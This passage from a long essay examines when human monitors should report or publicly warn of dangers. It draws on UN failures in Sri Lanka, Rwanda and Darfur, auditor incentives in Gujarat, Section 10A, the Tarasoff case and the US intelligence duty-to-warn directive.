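The officials gave other reasons in their emails and later explanations. They worried about the government's reaction, the safety of staff, and legal and political repercussions. They also wanted to keep access to displaced people and were trying to negotiate a pause in the fighting so that civilians could escape. Some of these concerns about speaking out were serious, but none had any bearing on whether the deaths had happened. By calling the figures unverified, the officials presented a judgement about consequences as a judgement about evidence, which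 made it harder for anyone to ask whether the silence was achieving anything. According to the United Nations review, the UN never obtained a pause that would have let civilians reach safety, and the government strictly limited UN access to the camps.

Sri Lanka's Foreign Ministry rejected the review's allegations against the government as unsubstantiated and "replete with conjecture and bias". UN officials disagreed more about whether publishing specific numbers would have made a difference. Some told the panel it would have made little, because the UN had already spoken of thousands of deaths. The executive summary that Lee published records the opposite view, that many people might have lived if the UN had publicised the figures early. Nobody can settle this now, but the officials who said the numbers didn't matter had worked to keep them out of a press release, which suggests they expected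 the numbers to have some effect.

### Whether publishing needs stronger evidence

The formula gives different thresholds for different listeners, because they react differently and a mistake does more harm with some than with others. A monitor may therefore know enough to tell one listener but not another. The figures below for headquarters and the newspaper are invented, like those for the traders, and L is 200 throughout.

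| Whom the inspector tells | Chance it averts the harm (q) | Cost of speaking (c) | Extra cost if false (f) | How likely the story must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her headquarters | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| The traders | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| A newspaper | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 15.6% |

The standard for publishing should normally be higher than the standard for reporting internally. Headquarters can record a doubtful report, ask questions and correct a mistake the next morning, but a newspaper's readers may never see the correction, and the army may expel the inspectors whether or not the story was true. If the standards were the same, the inspector would either publish rumours or withhold the doubtful reports her superiors most need to check.

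A higher standard for publishing can become an excuse for never publishing, as happened in Sri Lanka, unless someone decides in advance what would meet it. The evidence needed also depends on the exact claim. The UN needed an accurate count to say how many civilians had died, but much less to say that shells were killing large numbers of them inside the no-fire zones. Each of several thousand reports might be doubtful, but it was hardly possible that they were all false, particularly once two of the UN's own staff had watched the shells land. "At least 2,683" is a modest claim even if a few of the entries are wrong, since the true number was almost certainly higher.

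Saying who fired the shells requires separate evidence, such as the direction of fire. A monitor that is sure of the deaths but less sure who fired can report the deaths and state its doubts about the culprit. It should not name one side on evidence it would consider too weak to name the other.

### The duty to inquire

All of this assumes that the monitor has some information to weigh, but a monitor that never looks can always truthfully say that it does not know. The law on genocide partly rules out this excuse, because a state's duty begins when it "should normally have learned" of the risk. Morally, the excuse is weaker for someone whose job is to look. When the baker tells the inspector about the stove, the inspector has a specific reason for concern and can easily check by asking to see inside or ringing a colleague. If she decides not to ask because she would then have to act on the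 answer, she has already failed the traders, even if the shells turn out to be safe.

The UN had failed in this way in Sri Lanka before anyone argued about verification. The panel found that neither headquarters nor the team in Colombo had tried to ensure adequate monitoring, despite years of warnings from UN human rights experts. The UN did have working groups on protection, and its plans mentioned protection so prominently that some diplomats wrongly assumed it had a system for monitoring attacks on civilians. In early 2009 the minutes of the forum on child protection dealt largely with matters such as counselling, child-friendly spaces and training. Yet the resident coordinator estimated in his letter of 7 February that the fighting had killed or wounded at least 750 children since 20 January. An informal note to a Security Council working group, covering February to mid-June, listed 46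 children killed and 16 maimed.

The panel accepted that the government had refused to admit a human rights mission, but it thought the UN should have pressed harder for one from 2007 and, failing that, monitored the war from headquarters using whatever sources it had. Losing access to a place therefore did not end the duty to find out what was happening there.

Inquiry can matter even when each source is poor. Suppose the inspector gives the baker's story a 1 per cent chance of being true, which is below the threshold for warning the traders. She then finds a delivery driver who also describes leaking shells, and judges that he would be nine times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. The odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, and the probability to about 8 per cent. A third source of the same quality raises it to 45 per cent. This works only if the sources are independent, so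 the driver's account adds nothing if he heard the story from the baker.

The driver may well have spoken to a different inspector, and a third may have noticed a burning smell near the wall. None of the three inspectors has enough to justify a warning, so if each waits until she does, the traders will never get one. Each should therefore pass on fragments too weak to act on, and someone must have the job of putting them together. That person needs to know where every fragment came from, to avoid counting one rumour three times, and needs either the authority to act on the result or a quick way to reach someone who has it. The Crisis Operations Group was good at putting fragments together. The UN's working group on Sri Lanka in New York did not turn information into action, because its members treated it as a place for sharing information and made few decisions there.

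The duty to inquire has limits. A monitor cannot investigate every rumour, and her questions may endanger the people who answer them. In Sri Lanka, the UN found listening devices in its offices and vehicles, and international staff assumed that outsiders were reading their email. A monitor working under those conditions may have to leave a piece of information out of the shared file to protect the person who supplied it, such as a doctor.

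## Reporting to superiors and to the party in control

The inspector at the locked depot has now heard about leaking shells from both the baker and the delivery driver, and she gives the story about one chance in twelve. That is more than enough for a message to headquarters. The duty officer who will read it has never seen the depot, so she might write:

> A market trader told me at 10.40 today that a soldier he knows has seen leaking shells beside a stove in the depot. A delivery driver separately described leaking shells. I have not been inside since last month. I put the chance that this is true at about one in twelve. If it is, an explosion on a market day could kill 200 people. Please get the army to let me in tomorrow and to keep the stove unlit until then. The next market is on Thursday, so I need an answer by noon on Wednesday. I am sending this to the duty officer and the chief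 inspector, and will ring both at 14.00 to check that they have read it.

The officer can tell from the monitor's report what she saw, what other people told her, how far she believes them, and what she wants him to do. Monitors can easily leave out the request because it seems obvious, but a reader who finds no request may file the report without acting on it.

If she has no reply by noon on Wednesday, she will know that her report has failed and can escalate before Thursday's market. Had she asked for an answer "soon", she could still be waiting after the market, unsure whether it had failed. The list of recipients makes it harder for either of them to say later that he never saw the message, or that he thought the other was dealing with it.

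The message leaves out the baker's name. The monitor should put it in a separate note for the chief inspector, since reports tend to reach more people than their authors expect and the army may well get a copy. A busy officer may stop reading at the odds of "one in twelve", so it helps to give the 200 deaths in the next sentence.

### Telling the party in control first

The party in control can usually act fastest. If the two officers see a cooking fire beside the shells, they should tell the sentry at once and write their report afterwards. The commander does not want his depot to explode and gains nothing by hiding the fire. The same is true of most hazards that come from neglect or ignorance, such as a flooded floor or a faulty valve.

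A militia's secret arms cache is different, because the people in control already know about it and want to keep it. Telling them gives them time to move the weapons and a reason to look for whoever told the monitor. A monitor that learns of such a cache should tell its superiors first and, if it can, photograph the weapons or note their serial numbers before anyone in the militia hears of its interest.

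A monitor can judge the risk of telling the party in control by asking what that party would do if it had known about the hazard all along. The risk is small if the worst it could do is nothing, but if it could destroy evidence, punish a source or carry out an attack sooner, the monitor needs to protect the evidence and the source before telling it.

Many cases fall in between. The depot's commander may be embarrassed enough to remove the stove and also punish the baker's cousin. The inspector could ask to see that part of the depot, as she is entitled to, without mentioning any story. But a precise request can identify a source as surely as a name, especially if only four soldiers work there.

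The party in control may also be divided. A minister who wants to stop a militia may not control it, and an official in his office may pass the monitor's information to the militia.

### The cable of 11 January 1994

In January 1994 a UN mission was overseeing a peace agreement in Rwanda between the Hutu-dominated government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a Tutsi-led rebel force. An opposition politician put the mission in touch with an informant who said he was a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the militia of President Juvénal Habyarimana's party. The mission's commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled the informant's account to UN headquarters in New York.

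*Request for Protection of Informant* (Dallaire, 1994) reports that the militia had trained 1,700 men and scattered them around the capital, Kigali, in groups of 40. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in the city, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to provoke Belgian peacekeepers and kill some of them, so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. The informant offered to show the UN a cache of at least 135 weapons if it protected him and his family.

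Dallaire wrote that he intended to act within 36 hours and was planning a raid on the cache. He asked for guidance only on protecting the informant. He also admitted that the informant's sudden change of heart troubled him and that the tip might be a trap.

The cable is a good report in most respects. Dallaire described the source, stated his doubts and gave a time for the operation. But he titled it as a request for protection and put the warning about extermination in the sixth of twelve paragraphs, so a hurried reader could have thought it was about asylum. He also addressed it only to the Secretary-General's military adviser, Maurice Baril. Baril showed it to the leaders of the peacekeeping department, including its head, Kofi Annan, and Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza.

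The independent inquiry that the United Nations published in 1999 traces what happened next. New York replied the same evening that the mission should take no action until it received clear guidance. The next day it refused permission for the raid. The Security Council had authorised the mission only to contribute to Kigali's security within a weapons-free area "established by the parties", and headquarters thought that a raid clearly went beyond this. It told Dallaire and the mission's civilian head, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, to do the following instead, provided they considered the informant reliable:

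1. Inform the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States, and ask them to put similar pressure on the president.
2. Tell President Habyarimana about the militia's activities, on the assumption that he did not know of them, and insist that he stop them.
3. Ask him to report within 48 hours on what he had done, including recovering the weapons.

If violence broke out in Kigali, headquarters added, the information about the militia would have to go to the Security Council.

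Dallaire and Booh-Booh carried out these instructions. In a cable of 12 January, included in a list compiled by the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, Dallaire described President Habyarimana as "very scared". Habyarimana denied knowing about the militia's activities and promised to investigate. The leaders of his party denied everything. Booh-Booh thought the meetings had been a good idea, since they might force the plotters to change their plans. But he also cabled that the party's president had seemed unnerved and had reportedly ordered his people to distribute weapons faster.

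The assumption that Habyarimana did not know was weak from the start, because Dallaire had complained to him a week earlier about the distribution of arms to the president's supporters. The informant also believed that Habyarimana did not fully control his party. If Habyarimana was involved, the meeting alerted one of the people responsible, and if he was not, he may have been unable to stop them.

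The president's 48-hour deadline ran out on 14 January. That evening he telephoned the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, about the deadlock over forming a new government. According to the note of the call, Boutros-Ghali assured him that the UN trusted his leadership. Nearly three weeks later, Booh-Booh reported that the president had never told the mission what he had done about the militia.

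The informant, whom Dobbs (2014) identifies in *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* as Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, also fared badly. UN officers told him on 20 January that he would not get asylum. He kept meeting them for a while, but when they asked for his lists of Tutsi he replied, "Where is my security?" Other militiamen had begun to suspect him, and in February he disappeared. He later joined the RPF, and his family heard that he had died in battle. Nobody has shown that the conversation with Habyarimana exposed him. Still, Booh-Booh noted that its details had bewildered the party's leaders, and few people can have known them. Dallaire told the Rwanda tribunal in 2004 that leaks inside his own mission had made it impossible to protect the man in Rwanda (IRIN, 2004).

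### Refusing the raid and keeping the warning back

The genocide began on the night of 6 April 1994 and killed about 800,000 people. The United Nations inquiry criticised officials mainly for what they failed to do with the information. It did not blame the genocide on the refusal of the raid. It saw no reason to criticise headquarters for its reading of the mandate, and thought that 135 weapons were too few to have determined the outcome.

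Annan and Riza did not brief Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali or tell the Security Council. A copy of the cable reached Boutros-Ghali's office, but he said that nobody showed it to him until later. The inquiry thought that telling three embassies was no substitute for telling the whole Council, and that headquarters should have told the Council by early February at the latest, when it was clear that President Habyarimana had done nothing. If headquarters believed that the mandate ruled out raids, it should have told the Council that this was a dangerous weakness. The inquiry also found it "incomprehensible" that nobody kept pressing Habyarimana to do what he had promised.

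Withholding the warning may have done harm even before the killing began. Boutros-Ghali tried to hurry the Rwandan parties by threatening to withdraw the peacekeepers, on 14 January and again on 1 March. According to the informant, extremists were already planning to kill Belgian soldiers to make Belgium withdraw its troops. The inquiry concluded that the threat may have encouraged the extremists to obstruct the peace process.

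Officials in New York had reasons for caution, because peacekeepers had recently died in Somalia and the information was doubtful. The Rwanda tribunal later found that the army had armed and trained the militia, but it was not convinced that the purpose was to exterminate Tutsi, and it found that the informant had lied about his own commando training. But a good part of his story had held up by the end of 13 January. He led a peacekeeper to about 50 rifles at the party's headquarters on 12 January and showed the peacekeepers three more caches the following evening.

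These reasons support the refusal to send soldiers on a raid that might have been a trap. They do much less to explain why headquarters did not tell the Council, since it could have passed on the warning along with every doubt about it.

The Council might not have acted in any case. Dobbs argues that the Secretariat was carrying out the wishes of the Council's permanent members, above all the United States, which knew of the growing crisis and did not want to take risks in Rwanda. But several of the Council's ten other members told the inquiry that the Secretariat had given them poor information. When the killing started, some of them learned from non-governmental organisations that it was genocide. These members had no chance to argue for action in January, though they might have lost the argument anyway.

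### Sixteen incidents in Darfur

In Rwanda, headquarters withheld the warning its field commander had sent, but in Darfur, in western Sudan, much of the information never left the mission. Aicha Elbasri became spokesperson of UNAMID, a joint peacekeeping mission of the UN and the African Union, in August 2012. Within days, a journalist asked her about violence around Tawila. Her colleagues told her the area was calm, and she told him so. A UNAMID team later confirmed that government soldiers had spent three days there beating, raping and looting.

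In *Testimony of Aicha Elbasri* (2016), Elbasri told a US House committee that she had asked the deputy force commander why his men had not reported seeing government forces move with a militia. He replied, "Sometimes we have to behave like diplomats." She also described a rule that staff should not report government bombing unless they had seen the craters. The government kept the peacekeepers away from the places it bombed, so they could watch an aircraft drop bombs, hear the explosions, and still have to write "alleged bombings".

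The most serious case concerned an attack on Hashaba in September 2012 that killed at least 70 people. According to Elbasri, the mission's own police, soldiers and human rights staff had gathered evidence that government ground forces took part. But the cable to New York blamed Arab armed groups and said the army's ground forces were not involved.

Elbasri resigned in April 2013. The following month she asked the peacekeeping department to investigate, but got no answer. At the end of August she approached the UN's internal oversight office, which told her in December that it had referred the matter to the department that supports field missions. She then gave the documents to a journalist at *Foreign Policy*. After the magazine published them and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court called for an inquiry, the Secretary-General appointed a review team.

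The United Nations' *Report of the Review Team into Allegations of Manipulation of Reporting* (2014) covers 16 incidents. The team could not substantiate the allegations in 11 of them and found faults in the reporting of the other 5. In the Hashaba case, there was reasonable evidence that the Border Guards, a government force, had taken part, but the mission did not report this to UN headquarters in New York. In another case, militiamen threatened to find and kill members of the Zaghawa ethnic group in a UN convoy. The mission reported only that the convoy had turned back after losing time at a checkpoint.

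The team found no evidence of an intentional cover-up, but it did find that the mission was censoring its own reports. These conclusions are closer to Elbasri's than they sound, since somebody chose to leave out the threat at the checkpoint. The team seems to mean that staff left such things out to avoid trouble with Sudan, which could delay visas and block patrols, rather than to protect the culprits. The staff's motive matters when deciding how to discipline them, but the Security Council was uninformed either way.

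Elbasri and the team disagree more sharply about the role of headquarters in New York. The team says UNAMID never sent headquarters its verification report on Tawila. Elbasri says the head of peacekeeping received confirmation of the attack in a cable dated 3 October 2012, and that his department left the confirmation out of what it drafted for the Council. She had seen the cables and gave the team extensive documents. The team examined hundreds of documents and contacted most of the senior staff involved, but it never went to Darfur, and the UN published only a summary of the team's report. Without the cables, outsiders cannot tell who is right about what headquarters knew.

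UNAMID's central mistake was to demand the same certainty for a confidential cable as for a press release. If nobody could prove who the attackers were, the mission changed "suspected government forces" to "unidentified assailants" in its reports to New York. It could have reported both the suspicion and the reasons to doubt it. The review team recommended that UNAMID automatically send headquarters all its verification reports on attacks, so that no one in the mission would have to decide whether a report was too sensitive. It also found that the UN was poor at keeping its cables confidential, which gave staff a sensible reason to leave out sensitive information.

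Their fear of Sudan was also reasonable. The Secretary-General sent the findings to the Security Council on 29 October 2014. The next day, according to Security Council Report's *Sudan (Darfur)* (2014), Sudan's ambassador wrote that his government would have to revisit its cooperation with the mission.

### What the UN changed

In UNAMID's *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General*, the spokesman promised that the mission would report fully in future and linked the promise to Human Rights Up Front. The UN had launched this initiative in late 2013 after the review of its failures in Sri Lanka. The plan had six main actions and, by Kurtz's count in *Courage and Coherence* (2015), more than 60 measures. The second action was to give member states "candid information" about people at risk of serious violations (reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Assessing the UN's new "Rights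 Up Front" Action Plan*, 2014). If officials had followed that rule in January 1994, the Council would have seen Dallaire's warning.

The initiative had some early success. The Universal Rights Group, a think tank, says people have credited it with influencing the decision to shelter civilians on UN bases in South Sudan, which saved thousands of lives. But Russia, China and many developing countries opposed it from the start because they saw it as a possible pretext for intervention. The UN's deputy head told governments in 2016 that its design was as "light and informal as possible", and António Guterres, who became Secretary-General soon afterwards, did not make it a priority.

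In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. As in Sri Lanka, the UN's senior official in the country had discouraged public criticism to keep on good terms with the government. Damplo and Saad, who studied what happened to Human Rights Up Front, conclude that it never became fully established. They say the UN ended its director-level post in 2017, while the Universal Rights Group says China and Russia blocked funding for such a post in 2018. Some officials say the work continues within a broader crisis-prevention programme. In February 2024 the UN also issued an "agenda for protection", which United Nations (2024) cites.

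An older reform, the UN's 2011 human rights due diligence policy on support to non-UN security forces, has lasted better. The UN adopted it because in 2009 its peacekeepers in eastern Congo were supplying Congolese army units, some of which were killing and raping civilians. Before helping an army or police force, UN officials must assess the risk that it will commit grave violations, and they must refuse if the risk is real and the authorities will not reduce it. If they later receive reliable information that a force they support is committing such violations, they must raise it with the authorities and suspend support if the violations continue.

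Unlike the promise of candour, this policy gives a report consequences, but it also reduces the UN's influence. In early 2015 the mission in Congo withheld support from an offensive because the government had chosen two generals whom the UN suspected of abuses. The government kept the generals and rejected the UN's help, and the two did not cooperate again for about a year. The UN had stopped helping the generals, but it also had less say in what their soldiers did. The Security Council invoked the policy again in December 2023, when it set terms for funding African Union peace operations.

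### Why nobody picks up the phone

People who learn of an emergency do not always report it. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One voice, which was a recording, began to choke and ask for help, as if the speaker were having a seizure. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell someone. Of the students who thought they alone could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before the voice cut out. The figure fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were. Many of those who had done nothing were trembling and seemed unable to decide what to do.

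Footage of real conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 91% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm or help someone, and this was more likely when more bystanders were present.

The two results are compatible, because one measures how often each person acts and the other how often anyone does. Suppose five students each have a 31% chance of reporting and decide independently. The chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. For two students at 62% it is about 86%, and for a single student it was 85%. So extra bystanders barely changed the victim's chance of getting help in the laboratory, but raised it in the streets.

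One likely reason is that people in a street can see whether anyone has stepped in, while the students could not see one another. The commission's ten inspectors are more like the students, since each writes to headquarters from a different town. With a shared log of who has reported what, each inspector could see whether a report is still needed. The commission could also make one inspector responsible for each site, so that everyone knows whose report to expect. But neither study tested people whose job is to report, and inspectors may do better than students who came to talk about college.

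### Who pays for the report

A monitor may also file a false report. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 factories, conducted with the regulator.

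The researchers chose about half the factories at random for the new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited some factories to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

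The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much the random assignment, the central fund, the repeat visits and the bonuses each contributed to the improvement. But it shows that monitors who had been writing false reports could report far more accurately under different incentives, and it suggests that replacing dishonest individuals would not have been enough. The peacekeepers in Darfur depended on Sudan for visas and access, just as the auditors depended on factories for fees. The UN cannot choose host governments at random, but it could copy the repeat visits by having a second team check a sample of a mission's reports against its patrol logs.

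### A ladder with deadlines

Elbasri spent seven months trying to get the UN to investigate, and the matter never passed automatically to someone else when an official failed to respond. American law gives auditors a procedure with automatic escalation, in Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. It applies when an auditor finds signs that a listed company may have broken the law, and the regulator at the top of the reporting chain is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

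| What has happened | Who must act, and how | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor learns that the company may have done something illegal | The auditor decides whether this is likely, and considers the effect on the accounts | None |
| An illegal act is likely, and is not clearly trivial | The auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, or the whole board if there is no committee | As soon as practicable |
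| The act materially affects the accounts, senior management has not put it right in time, and the failure is serious enough to justify a non-standard audit opinion or resignation | The auditor reports its conclusions to the whole board | As soon as practicable |
| The board has received that report | The company notifies the SEC and sends the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day |
| The auditor has not received the copy in time | The auditor gives its report to the SEC, whether or not it also resigns | One more business day |

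The company gets the first chance to correct the problem and then to disclose it, which respects its right to run its own affairs. But the board cannot delay the process by ignoring the auditor's report. Like the nuclear inspectors, the auditor does not have to decide whether going higher would be disloyal, because the rules have already settled that. Section 10A also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the contents of its report to the SEC.

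The early steps are weaker because they have no deadlines, and an auditor that wants to keep its client can take a long time to conclude that an illegal act is "likely" or that management's response is inadequate. The procedure also covers only illegal acts, so it would not apply to a factory that might explode but is breaking no law. Even an illegal act must materially affect the accounts before it has to be reported to the SEC.

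Headquarters gave Habyarimana a deadline of 48 hours in January 1994, but it planned to tell the Security Council only if violence broke out in Kigali. Under a rule like Section 10A, the missed deadline would have triggered the report, and the Council would have been warned by mid-January, almost three months before the genocide. For the depot inspector, such a rule would need to set deadlines in hours rather than business days and apply to risks to life rather than breaches of the law. She would also need someone above the commission to report to if it did not answer, and many monitors have no such person.

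## Warning the people in danger

It is past noon on Wednesday, and neither the duty officer nor the chief inspector has answered the message about the leaking shells. Tomorrow morning the traders will set up their stalls beside the depot wall. The inspector still thinks there is a one in twelve chance that the story is true. Under the rule for deciding when to speak, that is high enough to justify warning the traders, though only just if a false alarm would make them ignore the next warning.

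A warning can work even if the commander refuses to move the shells, but the inspector has much less control over a warning than over a report. If she speaks to forty stallholders, the army will probably know by evening and wonder who has been talking to her, which puts the baker's cousin in danger. If she waits until the market is full, people may panic and crush each other at the gate. And if she promised to speak only to the army and the commission, warning the stallholders breaks her word. She was plainly right to report the story, but that does not settle whether she should repeat it in the market.

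### A therapist who told the police

The best-known court case about a duty to warn began with a failed report to the police. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers picked Poddar up, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff.

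The hospital's director of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes, and ruled out any attempt to confine Poddar. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share a flat near her home. In October, shortly after Tarasoff got back, Poddar went to her house and killed her.

The victim's parents in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) said that nobody had warned them. The Supreme Court of California assumed their account of events was true in order to decide whether they could sue, and never ruled on whether the therapists had been negligent. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* says that word did reach the family through the police, and that the clinicians "had done everything but warn the victim".

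The court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he decides, or by the standards of his profession should have decided, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone. This might mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, calling the police, or something else. Moore had called the police. But the therapists knew that Poddar was free again, so the parents could argue that the therapists should then have warned his victim.

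The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. The judges cited older cases that held doctors liable for failing to tell a patient's family about a contagious disease. The campus police had no such relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her, although they had held him and knew why Moore wanted him confined. That part of the ruling weakens the case for a legal duty on monitors, since the two officers who drove past the depot look more like the campus police than like Moore.

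The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The judges replied that unnecessary warnings are "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings may save. They had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. But a warning does not take away the patient's freedom, so a therapist may give one on weaker evidence. Justice Mosk agreed that these parents could sue, because these therapists had actually predicted the killing. He thought the law would enter "the wonderland of clairvoyance" if it also held therapists liable for violence they had failed to foresee.

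The therapists also argued that they had to keep their patients' confidences. The judges accepted that patients need to speak freely and that few of those who make threats carry them out, so therapists should not routinely reveal what they hear. A therapist may break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger to others, and must then do so discreetly, protecting the patient's privacy as far as possible. The court wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The same rule would let an inspector who has promised secrecy tell the traders to keep away from the wall.

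Not all other states have copied California. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counts 37 states with statutes on warning or protecting potential victims. Some apply only if the patient has threatened an identifiable victim, and some permit the clinician to warn while others require it. The article also mentions a psychiatrist who was held liable for breach of confidentiality after giving a warning. According to *No duty to warn in California*, therapists in that state no longer have a duty to warn, only a duty to protect, which they can meet in any reasonable way that suits the case.

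There is a good reason for that change. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* points out that under the state laws it surveys, a warning is always enough to discharge the duty. A therapist who has phoned the victim can stop trying to hospitalize the patient, leaving the victim to deal with him alone. The inspector could make the same mistake by warning the traders and then dropping her request to enter the depot.

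### Whether a duty to warn costs lives

Justice Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, predicted that the new duty would lead to more violence. Some dangerous people would avoid treatment if they knew a therapist might report them. Others would come but hide their worst thoughts, and a patient who found out about a warning would lose the trust that makes treatment work. Therapists would also warn too often, since many patients make threats and a therapist who guessed wrong could be sued. To avoid that risk, some therapists would have the patient committed instead. Clark quoted an estimate that hospitals were already confining as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would have become violent.

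He could be right even if every warning worked. Suppose that treating violent patients prevents 20 killings a year in some state, and that a duty to warn saves three more people. If the duty also drives a fifth of those patients away from treatment, four people will die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody will be able to identify those four, though the three survivors will know that a warning saved them.

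Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested the prediction using the fact that American states adopted different kinds of duty at different times. The study uses a *fixed-effects model*, which in its simplest form looks like this:

homicide rate = state effect + year effect + β × (1 if the state has a mandatory duty that year, otherwise 0) + other factors

The state effect accounts for lasting differences, such as one state always having more murders than another, and the year effect accounts for changes that happen in all states at once. β then measures how much homicides rose in states that introduced a duty compared with states that did not. Edwards found that mandatory duties increased the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 per cent. If the rate is per 100,000 people, as homicide rates usually are, a state with 10 million inhabitants would have 40 more killings a year. The proposed explanation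 is Clark's, that patients forgo treatment that would have prevented violence.

Edwards reports that the result survived falsification tests and changes to the model, but there are reasons to be careful with it. A rise in homicides looks the same whether patients are avoiding therapists or therapists are turning away dangerous patients. States may have introduced the duty when violence was already rising for local reasons. Econometricians have recently shown that models of this type can give misleading results when laws start in different years and their effects change over time. The list of states is also debatable. Edwards has counted 33 with a mandatory duty, while another count gives 27, partly because it is unclear whether a state has the duty if its courts have only said they would impose it in a suitable case.

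The effect is also surprisingly large, since one homicide in twenty is a lot to attribute to people who would have confided in a therapist under a different law. The study is decent evidence that Clark's worry had some basis, but it would be rash to rely on the 5 per cent figure.

Monitors should take this worry seriously when they rely on people who can stop talking to them. The baker may say nothing next time, and the commander may keep the gate locked. An analyst who watches the depot by satellite does not face this risk. But Edwards studied laws, which patients could hear about before they met a therapist, and one discreet warning in an emergency is less likely to frighten people off than a published policy of always warning.

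### How American intelligence agencies give a warning

An intelligence agency that intercepts a phone call does not need the caller to go on trusting it, but it does need to hide the fact that it was listening. Intelligence Community Directive 191, the duty-to-warn rule that ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, issued in 2015, contains a procedure for warning people without giving this away:

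1. An employee who finds credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must tell the agency immediately. The intended victim may be of any nationality, and the target may be a building or other location.
2. A senior officer checks that the information is credible and specific enough for a meaningful warning.
3. A senior officer, who should not be the same person, decides whether there are grounds for waiving the duty. If there are none, the agency must resolve any doubt about the quality of the information in favour of warning.
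4. The agency records the threat and, where possible, writes a *tearline*, an unclassified passage for the victim that leaves out anything that could identify sources or methods.
5. The agency delivers the warning in person or by some other verifiable means. If the victim is in the United States, it first consults the FBI about how to do this. It may stay anonymous if that is the only way to protect its people, sources or operations.
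6. The agency keeps a record of the warning, or of its reasons for not giving one.

When there is no time to consult anyone, the agency may warn the victim first and tell the other agencies within five days. If two agencies disagree, the dispute can go as high as the Director of National Intelligence.

Using different officers for the second and third steps is clever. In Sri Lanka, UN officials who feared the consequences of publishing casualty figures said the figures were unverified. Under Directive 191, an officer who thinks a warning would be unwise has to defend that view openly, after a colleague has confirmed the information.

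An agency may waive the duty to warn if the victim already knows of the threat, or if a warning would unduly endanger Americans or their sources. It may also stay silent to protect a foreign government that supplied the information, or because it has no reasonable way to reach the victim. It need not warn people who are at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, or anyone it reasonably believes to be a terrorist, an assassin, a drug trafficker or "involved in violent crimes".

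This last waiver is hard to reconcile with a duty of rescue, because it applies even when a warning would be safe and effective, and it relies on a belief that no court has tested. A duty to rescue a drowning person would still hold if that person were a drug trafficker. The waiver is easier to defend for a terrorist who would use the extra time to attack someone else.

Directive 191 covers only deliberate violence, so it would not require an agency that learned of leaking shells beside a stove to warn the market traders.

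There is no public sign that the directive has changed since 2015. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it, under a notice that all such policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of the same name showed amendments made to other directives in 2025 but none to this one.

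Congress has considered a stricter rule for one threat, Iranian plots to kill Americans. The bill described in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would require every agency to give the FBI any credible and specific information about such plots. The FBI would have to warn the intended victim and notify committees of Congress, so someone outside the agencies would know that a warning was due.

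### The records on Jamal Khashoggi

The litigation over Jamal Khashoggi shows why that matters. Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who lived in the United States and wrote for the Washington Post, was killed in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on 2 October 2018. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, news reports indicated that American agencies had earlier intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. A kidnapping plan is one of the threats that trigger Directive 191.

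The Knight Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for records showing whether the agencies had carried out their duty to warn him. They did not sue over the failure to warn him, since the directive gives nobody an enforceable right. The intelligence agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had such records, a refusal that American lawyers call a *Glomar response*.

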